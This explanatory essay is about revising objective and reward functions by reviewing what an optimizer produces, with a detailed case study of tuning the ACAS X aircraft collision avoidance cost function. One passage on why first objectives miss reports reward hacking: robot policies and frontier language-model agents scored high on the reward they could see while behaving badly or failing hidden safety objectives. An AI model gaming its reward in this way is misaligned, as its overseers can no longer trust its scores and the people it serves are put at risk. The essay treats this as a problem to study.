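# Revising an Optimizer's Objective by Reviewing What It Produces

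## How the loop works and why a first objective is rarely right

Optimization is the search, usually by computer, for the best of many possible designs, plans or behaviors. Engineers use it to shape aircraft wings, and hospitals use it to plan radiation treatment. Before the search starts, somebody has to write a formula that defines "best", and people are not very good at this. They often notice what the formula left out only when they look at what the search found. They then change the formula and search again.

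The search procedure is called the optimizer, and the formula is called its objective. Engineers call the objective a cost function when lower is better. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a numerical signal, the objective is called a reward function, and higher is better. Most objectives are sums of terms, each multiplied by a weight that sets how much it counts relative to the others. People judge the finished result with an evaluation metric, which may or may not appear in the objective. The optimizer often produces a policy, which is a rule that determines what the system does in each situation.

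Each round of the loop has four steps: optimize, measure the result on the evaluation metrics, show it to reviewers, and revise the objective. Reviewers are the experts, users or affected people who inspect results and say what is wrong with them or which is better. The loop also needs people to write the objective, run the optimizer, and decide whether to accept the result or do another round. For an aircraft warning system, these might be an engineering team, its software group and an aviation authority, with a panel of pilots as reviewers. In a robotics laboratory, one doctoral student may fill every role. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports that researchers jokingly call the process "graduate student descent", after gradient descent, the standard algorithm for training neural networks. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues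 (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners of reinforcement learning, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

### The reward design problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave the problem its formal statement. They separated two quantities that are easy to run together. The reward R is what the learning program maximizes. The fitness F is a score for how well the resulting behavior serves its purpose. In the notation of later work, the designer's problem is to choose the R that maximizes

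E[F(A(R))]

Here A is the training procedure, A(R) is the policy that training on R produces, F is the designer's judgment of that policy, and E is an average over chance, including the environments the policy may encounter. The designer controls only R, but cares about the result after the policy has been trained and judged.

Setting R equal to F, the obvious choice, can work badly, as Singh and colleagues showed in a small simulation. Their agent lives on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness counts only the time steps on which the agent is not hungry, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best reward based on hunger alone also penalized thirst, which F does not count. The size of the penalty mattered a great deal. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, on a scale where rewards ran from −1 to 1, and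 some reward functions rewarded not being thirsty so much that the agent did not eat often enough. They found the 0.04 value by exhaustive search, and it would have been hard to guess in advance.

They could search exhaustively because their F was a few lines of code. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) consider a more realistic case in *Eureka*, a system in which a language model writes and revises reward functions. Their designer may have no formula for F and can only submit a policy and get a score back. Many real systems have no such score. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, assume that a correct reward for a self-driving car exists but that nobody has access to it. The designer instead has a test driver who says that the car cut in too close. In practice, people learn F through reactions to a few results at a time, so the work goes in rounds.

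### Choosing a weight

Suppose a team is designing a system that warns pilots about nearby aircraft. It simulates the same large set of encounters under three settings and counts collisions and alerts. (The numbers are invented.) Each alert adds a penalty of 1, because needless alerts distract pilots and teach them to ignore the system. The team has to choose the penalty for a collision. The table gives each setting's total penalty for three possible choices.

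| Setting | Collisions | Alerts | Total if a collision costs 10 | Total if it costs 100 | Total if it costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 900 | 920 | 1,100 | **2,900** |
| B | 3 | 400 | 430 | **700** | 3,400 |
| C | 6 | 150 | **210** | 750 | 6,150 |

A collision cost of 10 selects C, 100 selects B and 1,000 selects A. The selection changes from C to B at about 83 and from B to A at exactly 500. Two team members who consider a collision as bad as 150 alerts and 400 alerts don't need to settle their difference, because both values select B. If one of them says 600, they do, because 600 selects A. The cost function of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, has the same form with more terms. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) lists a large cost for collisions and smaller ones for issuing, strengthening or reversing an alert.

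None of the three settings is better than another on both metrics. A has the fewest collisions and the most alerts, C the reverse, and B lies between. Together they form a Pareto front, the set of solutions where improving one metric means worsening another. Setting the weight picks a point on the front. Conversely, as the textbook chapter *Multiobjective Optimization* points out, anyone who picks one design from such a set has indirectly chosen a single objective, though perhaps one that would have been hard to formulate beforehand. People who cannot say how many extra alerts they would accept to prevent one collision may still be able to say that they prefer B.

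### When no weight will do

The team settles on a collision cost of 100, which produces setting B. Pilots try it in a simulator and dislike it. In 40 cases, the advice changes partway through an encounter from climb to descend or vice versa. The team then finds another setting, D, with 3 collisions, 420 alerts and only 2 reversed alerts, and the pilots prefer it.

No positive penalties on collisions and alerts will make the optimizer rank D above B. The two settings have the same number of collisions, and D has 20 more alerts, so D is not on the Pareto front for those two metrics. The team has to start counting reversals. With a penalty of 100 per collision and 1 per reversal, B totals 740 and D totals 722. A and C total 1,100 and 750 even without their reversals, so D has the lowest total. Any penalty above about 0.53 per reversal puts D ahead of B.

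If the engineers misread the complaint as saying only that pilots find the alerts irritating, they might double the alert cost to 2. Setting C would then have the lowest total, at 900 against 1,100 for B, and collisions would rise from 3 to 6. The objective would still assign no cost to reversals.

Reweighting moves the answer along the existing front, while adding a term changes which solutions are on the front. *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning* argues that when a government planning model omits something important, the best plan may lie in the region the model marks as inferior. If reviewers consistently prefer a result that is worse than another on some metrics in the objective and better on none, they are most likely responding to something the objective does not count.

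A weighted sum can fail to select a good setting even when the objective has no missing term. Suppose a fifth setting has 4 collisions and 330 alerts. It belongs on the front because it has fewer alerts than B and fewer collisions than C. Yet if each alert has a weight of 1, no collision weight selects this setting, because the weight would have to be below 70 for it to beat B and above 90 for it to beat C. *Multiobjective Optimization* gives the geometric reason, which is that a weighted sum can reach only the convex parts of a front. This setting lies in a nonconvex part. The team can still get it by using a limit instead, asking for the fewest alerts with no more than 4 collisions. So before inventing a new term, it is worth checking whether the result that reviewers like is already on the front but out of the sum's reach.

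Revisions of real reward functions show the same division, though less cleanly. Ma and colleagues print a reward for a robot hand that has to turn an object, along with successive edits to it. One edit changes a parameter from 20 to 30. Another replaces a raw distance with a score that shrinks as the distance grows, in effect swapping an old term for a new one. A third adds a penalty for spinning the object too fast. Over successive rounds, parameter changes tend to become the main kind of edit. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared automated methods and found that additional rounds brought less and less improvement, probably because most of the rewards were weighted sums and later rounds mainly adjusted the coefficients. Adjusting coefficients can't supply a missing quantity, such as a count of reversals. That requires a new term, which takes more work because somebody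 has to notice the quantity and find a way to measure it.

### Why the first attempt misses

The pilots in the example knew from the start that they disliked contradictory advice, but nobody asked and they didn't think to mention it. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, measured how common such omissions are. They asked MBA students to imagine choosing a business school, as all of them had done in real life, and to write down every objective that mattered. The students then ticked the relevant objectives on a prepared list of 28 and matched these against what they had written. In the 62 usable answers, students wrote an average of 7.4 objectives and ticked 13.6, of which 7.6 matched nothing they had written.

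Some of that gap may come from students being generous to a list they were given, since ticking a box is easy. Generosity is a weaker explanation for what their rankings showed. When the students ranked the objectives by importance, 71% of them had failed to write down at least one of their own top five, and 10% had missed the one they ranked first. They were describing their own wishes about a familiar choice. An engineer who writes an objective on behalf of pilots or patients presumably starts with a less complete idea of what matters to them.

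Better questions would recover some of this, but they do not help with behavior that nobody has imagined. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) describe how this usually happens. A designer thinks of some training scenarios and checks that the reward leads to the right behavior in them. Then the robot meets a new type of terrain, where maximizing the same reward leads to something else. They conclude that a written reward is best treated as evidence about what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the scenarios the designer had in mind. This sequence is the basis for a model by He and Dragan of the whole design process, in which the designer fits a reward to a set of test environments, finds an environment where it fails, adds that one to the set and fits again. They warn that this process may never end for a car on public roads.

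A policy can score well on its objective while behaving very oddly. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* examined simulated humanoid robots on a benchmark whose designers had written reference rewards for walking and crawling. Nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and both raters judged all nine unnatural. Two raters are very few, but enough to establish that nobody intended this behavior. The researchers then scripted two policies by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place, and these scored about as well. In another simulation, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well on its reference reward while at one point pressing on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found a similar problem in frontier language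 models. With no training on the specific tasks, they scored high on the reward they could observe and poorly on safety objectives hidden from them.

Even a team that had included every term and foreseen every behavior would still have to set the weights, which requires knowing the trade-offs. In the alerting example, going from B to A avoids one collision but adds 500 alerts, while going from B to C removes 250 alerts but adds three collisions. These rates are unknown until someone runs the simulations, so before then the team can only guess how many extra alerts are worth accepting to avoid a collision.

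Energy planners have the same difficulty on a larger scale. Their models usually minimize cost and return only the cheapest system. Lombardi and Pfenninger (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop MGA to generate energy system design options matching stakeholder needs*, let the cost of a model of Portugal's energy system rise by up to 10% above the minimum and generated 260 designs, which vary in what gets built and where. People may well prefer one of these to the cheapest for reasons the model does not include, such as less dependence on imports, and the modelers do not know beforehand which trade-offs matter most. *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026) reports on eleven stakeholders considering the energy supply of a university campus. Evaluating a large and varied set drawn from 691 alternatives revealed the ranges within which they would accept each option. Reviewers may also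 change their standards as they look, an effect called criteria drift, so that the weights they would have given at the start are no longer the ones they want.

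## Revising a cost function by hand: the ACAS X collision avoidance system

The best documented case of the loop comes from aviation. Since the 1990s, large airliners have carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which warns pilots about nearby aircraft and, if a collision looks possible, instructs them to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. It is the last safeguard when flight planning and air traffic control have failed to keep two aircraft apart. In 2009 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began formal research on a successor, ACAS X, which uses an optimized cost function instead of written rules. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, by Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), describes how engineers took that cost function through nine iterations in fifteen months. All three researchers worked at MIT Lincoln Laboratory,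 which had also helped develop TCAS.

### A rule set that few people could change

The core of TCAS is simple, as Katz and colleagues describe it. The system extends the flight paths of both aircraft in straight lines. If the time to closest approach and the projected miss distance are both below set thresholds, it issues an alert. It then projects a standard climb and a standard descent, each after a five-second delay for the pilot to react, and selects the direction that keeps the aircraft farther apart. Finally, it selects the gentlest vertical rate that gives the required separation.

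The trouble lies in the rules that engineers added to this core to handle noisy sensors, several intruders at once, and when to strengthen, weaken or reverse an instruction. Some additions followed accidents. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew obeyed an air traffic controller and descended, although TCAS had told them to climb. The other crew was also descending, as TCAS had instructed. According to *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012), reversing the other crew's instruction would have prevented the collision, but the rules did not allow it. Engineers later wrote a modification for that situation.

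After several decades of this, the logic was full of rules "whose justification has been lost", according to Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010), *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*. A recent attempt to correct one part had caused unexpected effects in others. The next version, 7.1, contained only a few changes but took nearly six years to develop and validate. In Rosenkrans (2014), *ACAS X*, a flight safety magazine article, the FAA contractor Mike Castle says that only a few people really understood the code, and that the program had to rely on them for every improvement.

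Meanwhile, the TCAS rules suited the airspace less and less. More than 80% of TCAS alerts occur in normal operations, when the aircraft are safely and deliberately separated. About half of the recorded US alerts come from aircraft passing each other with 500 feet of vertical separation under visual flight rules.

The TCAS engineers already worked in rounds. They simulated encounters, studied the ones that went badly, edited the rules and simulated again. But they were editing the policy itself, and had to work out by hand how each edit would affect all other encounters. The ACAS X engineers edit the objective instead, and a computer derives the policy from it.

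### Replacing the rules with costs

ACAS X represents an encounter as a Markov decision process, a standard model for a series of decisions with uncertain outcomes. The model consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and costs. In ACAS X, five variables describe a state: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the instruction currently in force, and the time left until the aircraft are horizontally close. The actions are the possible instructions, including none. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, allowing for an intruder that accelerates or a pilot who reacts late. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means. Events such as an alert or a near collision incur costs.

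The expected cost of an action can then be written as

Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

Here C(s, a) is the immediate cost of taking action a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that state s′ follows. The minimum is the cost of the best action a′ in s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. Dynamic programming solves the equation backwards. It starts at the moment when the aircraft pass, when all that matters is whether they came too close, and works towards earlier moments one step at a time.

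The full problem may need as many as 10 million states, but the computation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer in 2012. It produces a table with the cost of every action in every state. In flight, the system looks up these costs once a second, averages them over the possible states if the sensors leave the state uncertain, and issues the instruction with the lowest cost. Engineers change the system's behavior by uploading a new table.

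Castle's (2014) FAA slides, *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) Overview*, give illustrative values for the main events. The values are rewards, so costs are negative.

| Event | Value |
|---|---|
| Near mid-air collision (within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally) | −1 |
| Alert | −0.01 |
| Reversal | −0.01 |
| Strengthening (a demand for a faster climb or descent) | −0.009 |
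| Clear of conflict (the message that the threat has passed) | +0.0001 |

With these values, one near collision counts as much as 100 alerts. Katz and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in ten near collisions are actual collisions, so an actual collision outweighs 1,000 alerts.

An example with invented probabilities shows how these costs determine when the system alerts. Two aircraft are approaching at almost the same altitude. Alerting now would leave a 0.1% chance of a near collision, for an expected cost of 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.011. If the system waits a few seconds, there is a 60% chance that the aircraft drift apart and need no alert. In the other 40% of cases the system can still alert, but the later alert leaves a 0.5% chance of a near collision, for an expected cost of 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.015. Waiting therefore has an expected cost of 0.4 × 0.015 = 0.006, so it is the better choice.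 If the cost of an alert were 0.001, alerting now would be better, with an expected cost of 0.002 against 0.0024 for waiting.

The optimized logic for ACAS X contains such a delay for aircraft at nearly equal altitudes. Nobody wrote a rule for it, and it surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

Castle describes how the engineers adjusted the relative weights until the system behaved as desired. The alert cost of 0.01 is thus a setting that produces good behavior, much like the thirst penalty of 0.04 in the simulation by Singh, Lewis and Barto. It need not match anyone's opinion of how bad an alert is.

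Engineers can also adjust the model's transition probabilities. Suppose the model assumes that pilots always take exactly five seconds to respond. The optimized policy will then issue no alerts in the last five seconds before a collision, because they could not help. A pilot who complains about the missing alerts has found a fault in the transition probabilities, and changing the costs would be the wrong way to fix it. Engineers can also have the system add costs during flight for conditions that the table leaves out, such as height above the ground.

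### One round of tuning

Each round began with metrics for safety, operational suitability, and pilot acceptability. The main safety metric was the risk ratio, the probability of a near collision when the system is used divided by the probability when it isn't. Operational suitability covered how often the system issued alerts when there was no danger, and how far those alerts would push aircraft off their paths. Pilot acceptability covered whatever might confuse pilots or reduce their trust in the system, above all reversals and instructions to cross the other aircraft's altitude.

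After computing a new table, the team simulated the new table and TCAS on the same encounters. To assess safety, they used millions of artificial encounters drawn from a statistical model of nine months of US radar data, because real near collisions are too rare. To assess suitability and acceptability, they replayed more than 100,000 recorded encounters from 21 busy areas around airports. Smaller models covered particular procedures, such as approaches to parallel runways.

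People then examined hundreds of individual encounters by hand over the nine iterations, especially those in which ACAS X and TCAS behaved very differently. When they found something undesirable, they described it in general terms so that software could search for it in the whole set. For example, they accepted a reversal only if the other aircraft had maneuvered after the first alert and created a dangerous chase. The equipped aircraft always follows its instructions in the simulations, so without such a maneuver, the first instruction must have been a poor choice.

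The policy table has millions of entries, too many to read, so the team also plotted slices of it to inspect the policy as a whole. The plots have time to closest approach on one axis and altitude on the other. One pair covers two level aircraft flying head-on. At 500 feet of separation, TCAS always issues an alert and ACAS X issues none, which accounts for much of the difference between the two systems in the visual-separation encounters.

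Each assessment ended with a list of acceptable and deficient areas. The evaluators defined the behavior they wanted, ranked the items and passed them to the tuning team, which looked for the cost that governed each one. If no existing cost could produce the desired change, the team could add a term. The standard throughout was to equal or beat TCAS on every metric.

### What the reviewers disliked and what changed

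Reversals were among the worst problems, and the first iteration produced nearly five times as many as TCAS. In one simulated encounter, the system reversed its instruction ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The engineers raised the cost of a reversal and put an infinite cost on any further reversal in the same encounter. By the ninth iteration, the system produced 65% fewer reversals than TCAS.

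A higher cost makes reversals rarer but still allows one when the safety benefit is large enough. An infinite cost is a ban, because no benefit can outweigh it. The ban removes the absurd sequences, but it would also block a second reversal in the rare case where one might help.

In its first three iterations, ACAS X issued fewer alerts than TCAS overall, but more of them were disruptive, telling pilots to climb or descend. Pilots object less to an instruction to level off, which they often intended to do anyway, and a flat cost per alert cannot express that preference. So the engineers raised the general alert cost and added a term that increased with the difference between the instructed vertical rate and the aircraft's current one. For an aircraft descending at 1,500 feet per minute, leveling off is a change of 1,500 and climbing at the standard rate is a change of 3,000. Over the next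 six iterations, gentler instructions replaced many of the climbs and descents, and ACAS X ended with 28% fewer disruptive alerts than TCAS.

Altitude crossings were harder to judge, because they are sometimes the safest option. When two aircraft are closing fast vertically, they may pass through each other's altitude before a pilot could respond to any other instruction. But pilots are reluctant to climb towards an aircraft above them, and a crossing can contradict what the controller has told them. The first iteration had 54% more crossings than TCAS. Many of these later turned into reversals, so the complaints about crossings and reversals partly had the same cause. The evaluators decided that crossings were acceptable only when the aircraft were closing fast vertically, and the team tuned the logic towards that standard. Holland and colleagues do not give the individual cost changes for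 this step. The final version had 53% fewer crossings than TCAS, partly because it issued fewer alerts. In nearly 40% of the encounters where TCAS ordered a crossing, ACAS X issued no alert.

After six rounds, ACAS X still issued 2,783 more alerts than TCAS, an increase of over a third, during approaches to parallel runways. The optimization model did not include these approaches, in which aircraft fly close together on purpose. The developers addressed the complaint about these alerts with a separate table, part of a variant called ACAS Xo. The variant applies to an aircraft that the pilot selects, while the general logic covers all other traffic.

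### Results after nine iterations

Holland and colleagues summarize the final version in a table, but several percentages in their running text differ from it. The figures here come from the table, because only the table agrees with the paper's abstract on the overall alert rate.

| Metric | Change from TCAS, summary table | Running text, where different |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | −59% | |
| All alerts | −59% | −50% |
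| Alerts at 500 feet separation | −67% | |
| Alerts at 1,000 feet separation | −71% | −55% |
| Disruptive alerts | −28% | |
| Disruptive alerts at 1,000 feet separation | −55% | −76% |
| Reversals | −65% | −68% |
| Crossings | −53% | |
| Strengthenings | +6% | |

None of the discrepancies changes the direction of a result. However, little of the safety gain came from the repeated revisions, since all nine iterations were substantially safer than TCAS, including the first one with its ten reversals. The revisions mostly improved behavior that the first cost function had weighted badly or left out.

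These results come from simulations, and the people who built and tuned the system also evaluated it. They used the same recorded encounters to find faults and to score the final version, so some of the improvement may be specific to those encounters. The set also favors ACAS X because it includes only encounters in which TCAS issued an alert, which leaves out any in which only ACAS X would have issued one. This makes the 59% drop in alerts less convincing than the change between iterations, since the first version had the same advantage and still did much worse than TCAS on reversals and crossings.

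There was also no second team tuning the same system in another way, so we cannot tell from this case whether inspection by experts did better than an automated search would have done. In the comparison with TCAS, the effect of revising the costs cannot be separated from the effect of replacing the rules with an optimized table. The fifteen months are not comparable to the six years for version 7.1, because the six years included validation and the fifteen months produced only a prototype for a flight test. The formal standard for ACAS X followed in 2018.

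### When one metric gets worse

The requirement to equal or beat TCAS on every metric was practical because people who disagree about how many reversals are worth one crossing can still agree that fewer of both is better. As long as the team could find a version that improved on TCAS on every metric, nobody had to decide how to weigh one metric against another.

Strengthenings were the exception, rising by 6% because the developers wanted less disruptive alerts. TCAS often starts with a forceful instruction and weakens it once the danger recedes, while ACAS X starts with the gentlest instruction that should be safe and strengthens it if the aircraft keep closing. In the simulations, TCAS weakened a climb or descent to a level-off more than 9,200 times, and ACAS X did so 14 times. The developers accepted slightly more late instructions to climb or descend more steeply in exchange for fewer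 unnecessary maneuvers at the start. That trade seems reasonable, but the developers had to decide on it themselves because the rule could not settle it.

Tuning continued after the 2013 paper and became more automated. Castle's slides describe software that searches over settings such as the reversal and strengthening costs. Each candidate takes five minutes of dynamic programming and twenty minutes of simulation, so the software uses a surrogate model, a quick statistical approximation of the simulation's results, to pick promising settings. Analysts review the leading candidates once a week, and the search's objective is updated to reflect their preferences. Katz and colleagues note that preference elicitation can infer the balance stakeholders want. In the notation introduced earlier, software now searches for R while people keep correcting a written approximation of F.

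The slides also give the number of simulated encounters in which each version issued an alert. Run 9 is the version for the 2013 flight test.

| Version | Encounters with alerts | Share of the TCAS figure |
|---|---|---|
| Run 9 | 98,546 | 70% |
| Run 11 | 118,576 | 85% |
| Run 12, conventional surveillance | 94,035 | 67% |
| Run 12, with satellite-based position reports | 86,115 | 61% |
| TCAS 7.1 | 140,265 | 100% |

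Alerts rose by 20% between runs 9 and 11. A label on the chart, apparently for run 11, marks the first tuning for altimetry bias (systematic errors in reported altitude), and this new requirement may explain the rise. Alerts came back down in run 12, and the slides also report better safety than in run 11 for encounters between two equipped aircraft. The chart's two rows for run 12 show that the lowest figure is partly due to better position data. The 70% figure for run 9 is consistent with the much larger reduction in the 2013 paper, because Castle's chart includes parallel approaches, formation flights and all military traffic.

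EUROCONTROL, the European organization for air traffic management, later evaluated the system from outside the development team. Its *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) compares TCAS with a revised version of ACAS Xa, the variant meant to replace TCAS on large aircraft. The radar data covered 12 million flight hours, and EUROCONTROL kept every encounter in which either system issued an alert, which removes the selection problem in the American set. Alerts fell by about 60%, from 1,624 to 638. The safety gain was between 16% and 24% when pilots follow their instructions, much smaller than in 2013. The two safety figures can't be compared directly because the version, the airspace and the encounter model had all changed. The European results are also simulated, using an encounter model adapted from Lincoln Laboratory's.

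The 6% trade had disappeared by then. In the radar data, strengthenings were 84% below TCAS when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system and about 65% below when only one did. But reversals had more than doubled in encounters with unequipped aircraft, and the radar data and the statistical model disagreed on whether they had risen overall. Several other metrics were worse than with TCAS:

- Between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, the risk ratio for two equipped aircraft rose from 0.36% to as much as 0.46%.
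- ACAS Xa issued alerts in 85% of very close encounters, against 97% for TCAS.
- In encounters with unequipped aircraft, 99 maneuvers took an aircraft more than 300 feet off its path, against 71 with TCAS.

EUROCONTROL nevertheless recommended accepting the system. The European criteria allowed a marginal loss of safety in some altitude bands if the overall benefit was substantial, and the standards groups had agreed that the missing alerts were acceptable in exchange for fewer alerts and lower collision risk. During tuning, the strict default was thus that the system should be equal or better on everything, and people argued for the exceptions one by one.

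Reviewers are still asking for changes. In January 2025 a regional jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington, at an altitude where collision avoidance systems give little or no maneuver advice. Rorie and Sadler (2026), in *Low Altitude RA Virtual Pilot Tabletop*, asked 12 pilots about a proposal to lower the altitude limits for this advice in ACAS Xa from 900 to 500 feet on approach and from 1,100 to 400 feet on departure. After discussing 11 scenarios, each involving a genuine threat, all 12 wanted the limits changed. The researchers had presented the sessions as a response to the accident. Several pilots worried that lower limits would cause unnecessary alerts during landing, but none of the scenarios included an unnecessary alert.

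## Choosing which results reviewers inspect

The ACAS X developers had more than 100,000 recorded encounters and examined a few hundred by hand. Reviewers can't object to a fault in an encounter they never see, so whoever picks the sample decides which faults they can raise.

### Random samples and comparisons with the old system

Random samples show common faults but usually miss rare ones. If a fault occurs in one case in 1,000 and reviewers inspect 200 random cases, they have an 18% chance of seeing it. For a 95% chance, they would need to inspect about 3,000 cases. Near collisions can be far rarer than one in 1,000. Katz and colleagues point out that measuring an event with a probability of one in a billion takes billions of simulated encounters, which is more than people can watch.

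Random cases show how often a fault occurs, which selected cases cannot. In aviation, airline pilots flying with a new system in ordinary service provide something close to a random sample. Nine months of such flights with ACAS Xa showed that its traffic alerts, the warnings that come before any instruction to maneuver, needed changes. The 279 scripted encounters in earlier flight tests were a narrower sample, because test pilots can fly only encounters in which the aircraft stay safely apart.

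The ACAS X team concentrated on encounters where the new system and TCAS behaved very differently. This saves a lot of time when people already accept the old system, because any new fault has to show up as a difference. But the sample leaves out faults common to both systems. Later rounds also miss shared faults if a team compares each version only with the one before.

### Searching for failures

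Another option is to have a computer look for failures. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, did this with prototypes of ACAS X. Their program controls the random numbers in a flight simulator, which determine how the pilots fly when they have no instruction to follow. It then searches for the sequence of random numbers with the highest score:

score = bonus for a near collision (or minus the miss distance, if there is none) + sum of log p

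Here p is the probability of each step under a statistical model of real traffic. The miss distance guides the search towards closer encounters, and the log p terms favor plausible ones. Without the log p terms, the program could always produce a collision by having one aircraft swerve into the other at the last moment.

The search found a near collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters. Lee and colleagues gave random simulation the same computing time, and it found none. In several of the 18, the aircraft crossed in altitude after the system issued an instruction but before the pilots began to respond, so an aircraft told to climb was by then below the other. With three aircraft, the search found 25 near collisions in 100 encounters. In some of these, all three aircraft received conflicting coordination messages and an instruction to fly at the same vertical rate, which left them no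 farther apart. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

A second version of the program runs ACAS X and TCAS side by side and looks for encounters in which only ACAS X fails to prevent a near collision. It returned 27,000 flight paths from 2,700 starting positions, and 28 of them contained such a failure. With the roles reversed, it found 39 in which only TCAS failed. In one of the 28, two aircraft were approaching each other vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X instructed both to level off, but too late for them to do so before they crossed. It then strengthened its instructions, which now brought the aircraft closer together. In the same encounter, TCAS issued no instructions and the aircraft missed each other.

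Lee and colleagues traced some of these failures to the late alerts that make ACAS X less of a nuisance. All 28 failures occurred in very unusual encounters, and preventing them could mean more alerts in other encounters. Reviewers who see only the failures can't judge this tradeoff, so they also need to know how often such encounters occur. A search that finds no failures also doesn't prove that none exist.

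The method has spread beyond aviation, and Katz and colleagues list applications to autonomous driving and large language models. But someone has to define failure before the search can start, which is easy for a near collision and much harder for behavior that reviewers will recognize as wrong only when they see it.

### What a written objective leaves open

The objective itself contains information about which cases are worth inspecting. As the first section mentioned, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat a written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. They call the problem of working back from one to the other inverse reward design. Their starting assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behavior in the cases they have in mind:

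P(v | w, M) ∝ exp(β × S)

Here v is the weights the designer wrote, w is the weights that would express what the designer wants, and M is the set of cases the designer considered. S is the score, under w, of the behavior that v produces in M. A higher β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each possible w.

Suppose a designer writes an objective for a delivery robot after looking at maps that contain only dirt and grass. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the route around the grass scores 2 points more than the shortcut across it if grass is bad, and the shortcut scores 1 point more if grass is harmless. With β = 1, a designer choosing whether to penalize grass does so 88% of the time if grass is bad and 27% of the time if it is harmless. If the two cases are equally likely at first, a written penalty raises the probability that grass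 is bad from 50% to 77%.

None of the maps contains lava, so a penalty on lava would not have changed any route. The lack of a penalty is therefore not evidence that lava is harmless, and the probability that it is harmful stays at 50%.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in simulation on maps where 5% of the terrain was lava. A robot that took the written reward literally often drove into it. Their robot instead considered many weightings consistent with the evidence and took the route with the best worst-case score, which usually kept it out of the lava. Both robots did worse when software had first sorted the terrain into known types. The software sometimes labeled lava as the target, which misled the literal robot. The sorting also made it harder for the cautious robot to infer which weights fitted the designer's behavior and how uncertain those weights were. A drawback of the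 cautious robot is that it also avoids good surprises, such as an unfamiliar pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot could use its uncertainty better by going back to the designer with questions.

### Picking the case that would teach the most

He and Dragan built a program that asks such questions, in the form of test scenes for a self-driving car. The program keeps a set of plausible weightings and estimates the information gain from each candidate scene M:

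gain(M) = H(now) − E[H(after the designer revises the objective for M)]

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty about the weights, and E is the average over the revisions the designer might make. If every plausible weighting produces the same drive through a scene, the gain is zero because the designer's answer can't distinguish between the weightings. The program shows the designer the scene with the largest gain. For the delivery robot, that might be a map with lava across the direct route.

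He and Dragan tried this with 14 robotics experts from their own institution. The simulated car had to merge into the leftmost lane, and its objective had six terms, including speed and distance from other cars. The experts revised the weights over four rounds, using scenes from the program, random scenes, or the most difficult scenes, where other cars and traffic cones were closest to the car. The researchers then counted seven kinds of rule violations, such as collisions and leaving the road, in scenes held back for the test. The program's scenes led to the fewest violations.

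Some of the most useful scenes looked easy. One, a fairly empty road with two other cars, led to a crash. The crowded scenes were often repetitive, and the experts had probably dealt with their difficulties in earlier rounds. A search for violations of the seven rules would have missed several of the drives that the experts rated worst, including some in which the car narrowly avoided a collision.

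This is a small study of a toy driving problem. The program has to plan a drive for every combination of weighting and candidate scene, which would be slow for a realistic car. More fundamentally, the program considers only weights on terms the objective already has. It can add a missing term and reinterpret all earlier answers, but only after a designer notices that the term is missing. There is little reason to expect the scenes it chooses to reveal missing terms better than a varied sample would.

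### Writing one objective per case

Designers usually have to find a single objective that works for all the cases, and a change that fixes one case often breaks another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let people write a separate objective for each case. Software then infers a common objective, treating each separate one as evidence of it, as in inverse reward design.

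They compared this with the usual method in two studies. In one, 30 people set weights for routes on a grid. In the other, 60 people set weights for a robot arm near a person and a vase. Separate objectives took 51% less time on average and led to 70% less regret on new cases, where regret is the loss in score compared with the best possible behavior. In the grid study, average ratings for ease of use rose from 2.35 to 5.49.

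Follow-up studies on the grid found smaller gains, averaging 26% less time and 44% less regret. The method helped most when each case involved three or four of the five types of terrain. When every case involved all five types, it did about as well as the usual method, because each case was then as complicated as the whole problem. The time saving was clear with five cases but not with three, seven or nine.

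People took longer to solve cases in which few objectives produced the right behavior, but the objectives they wrote for those cases worked better on new ones. A case that almost any weights can handle is easier to work on but gives little evidence about which weights are right.

In all of these studies, the researchers showed participants the correct route and asked them to reproduce it. In practice, reviewers have to decide what is correct, so the time savings may not carry over.

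### What an average score can hide

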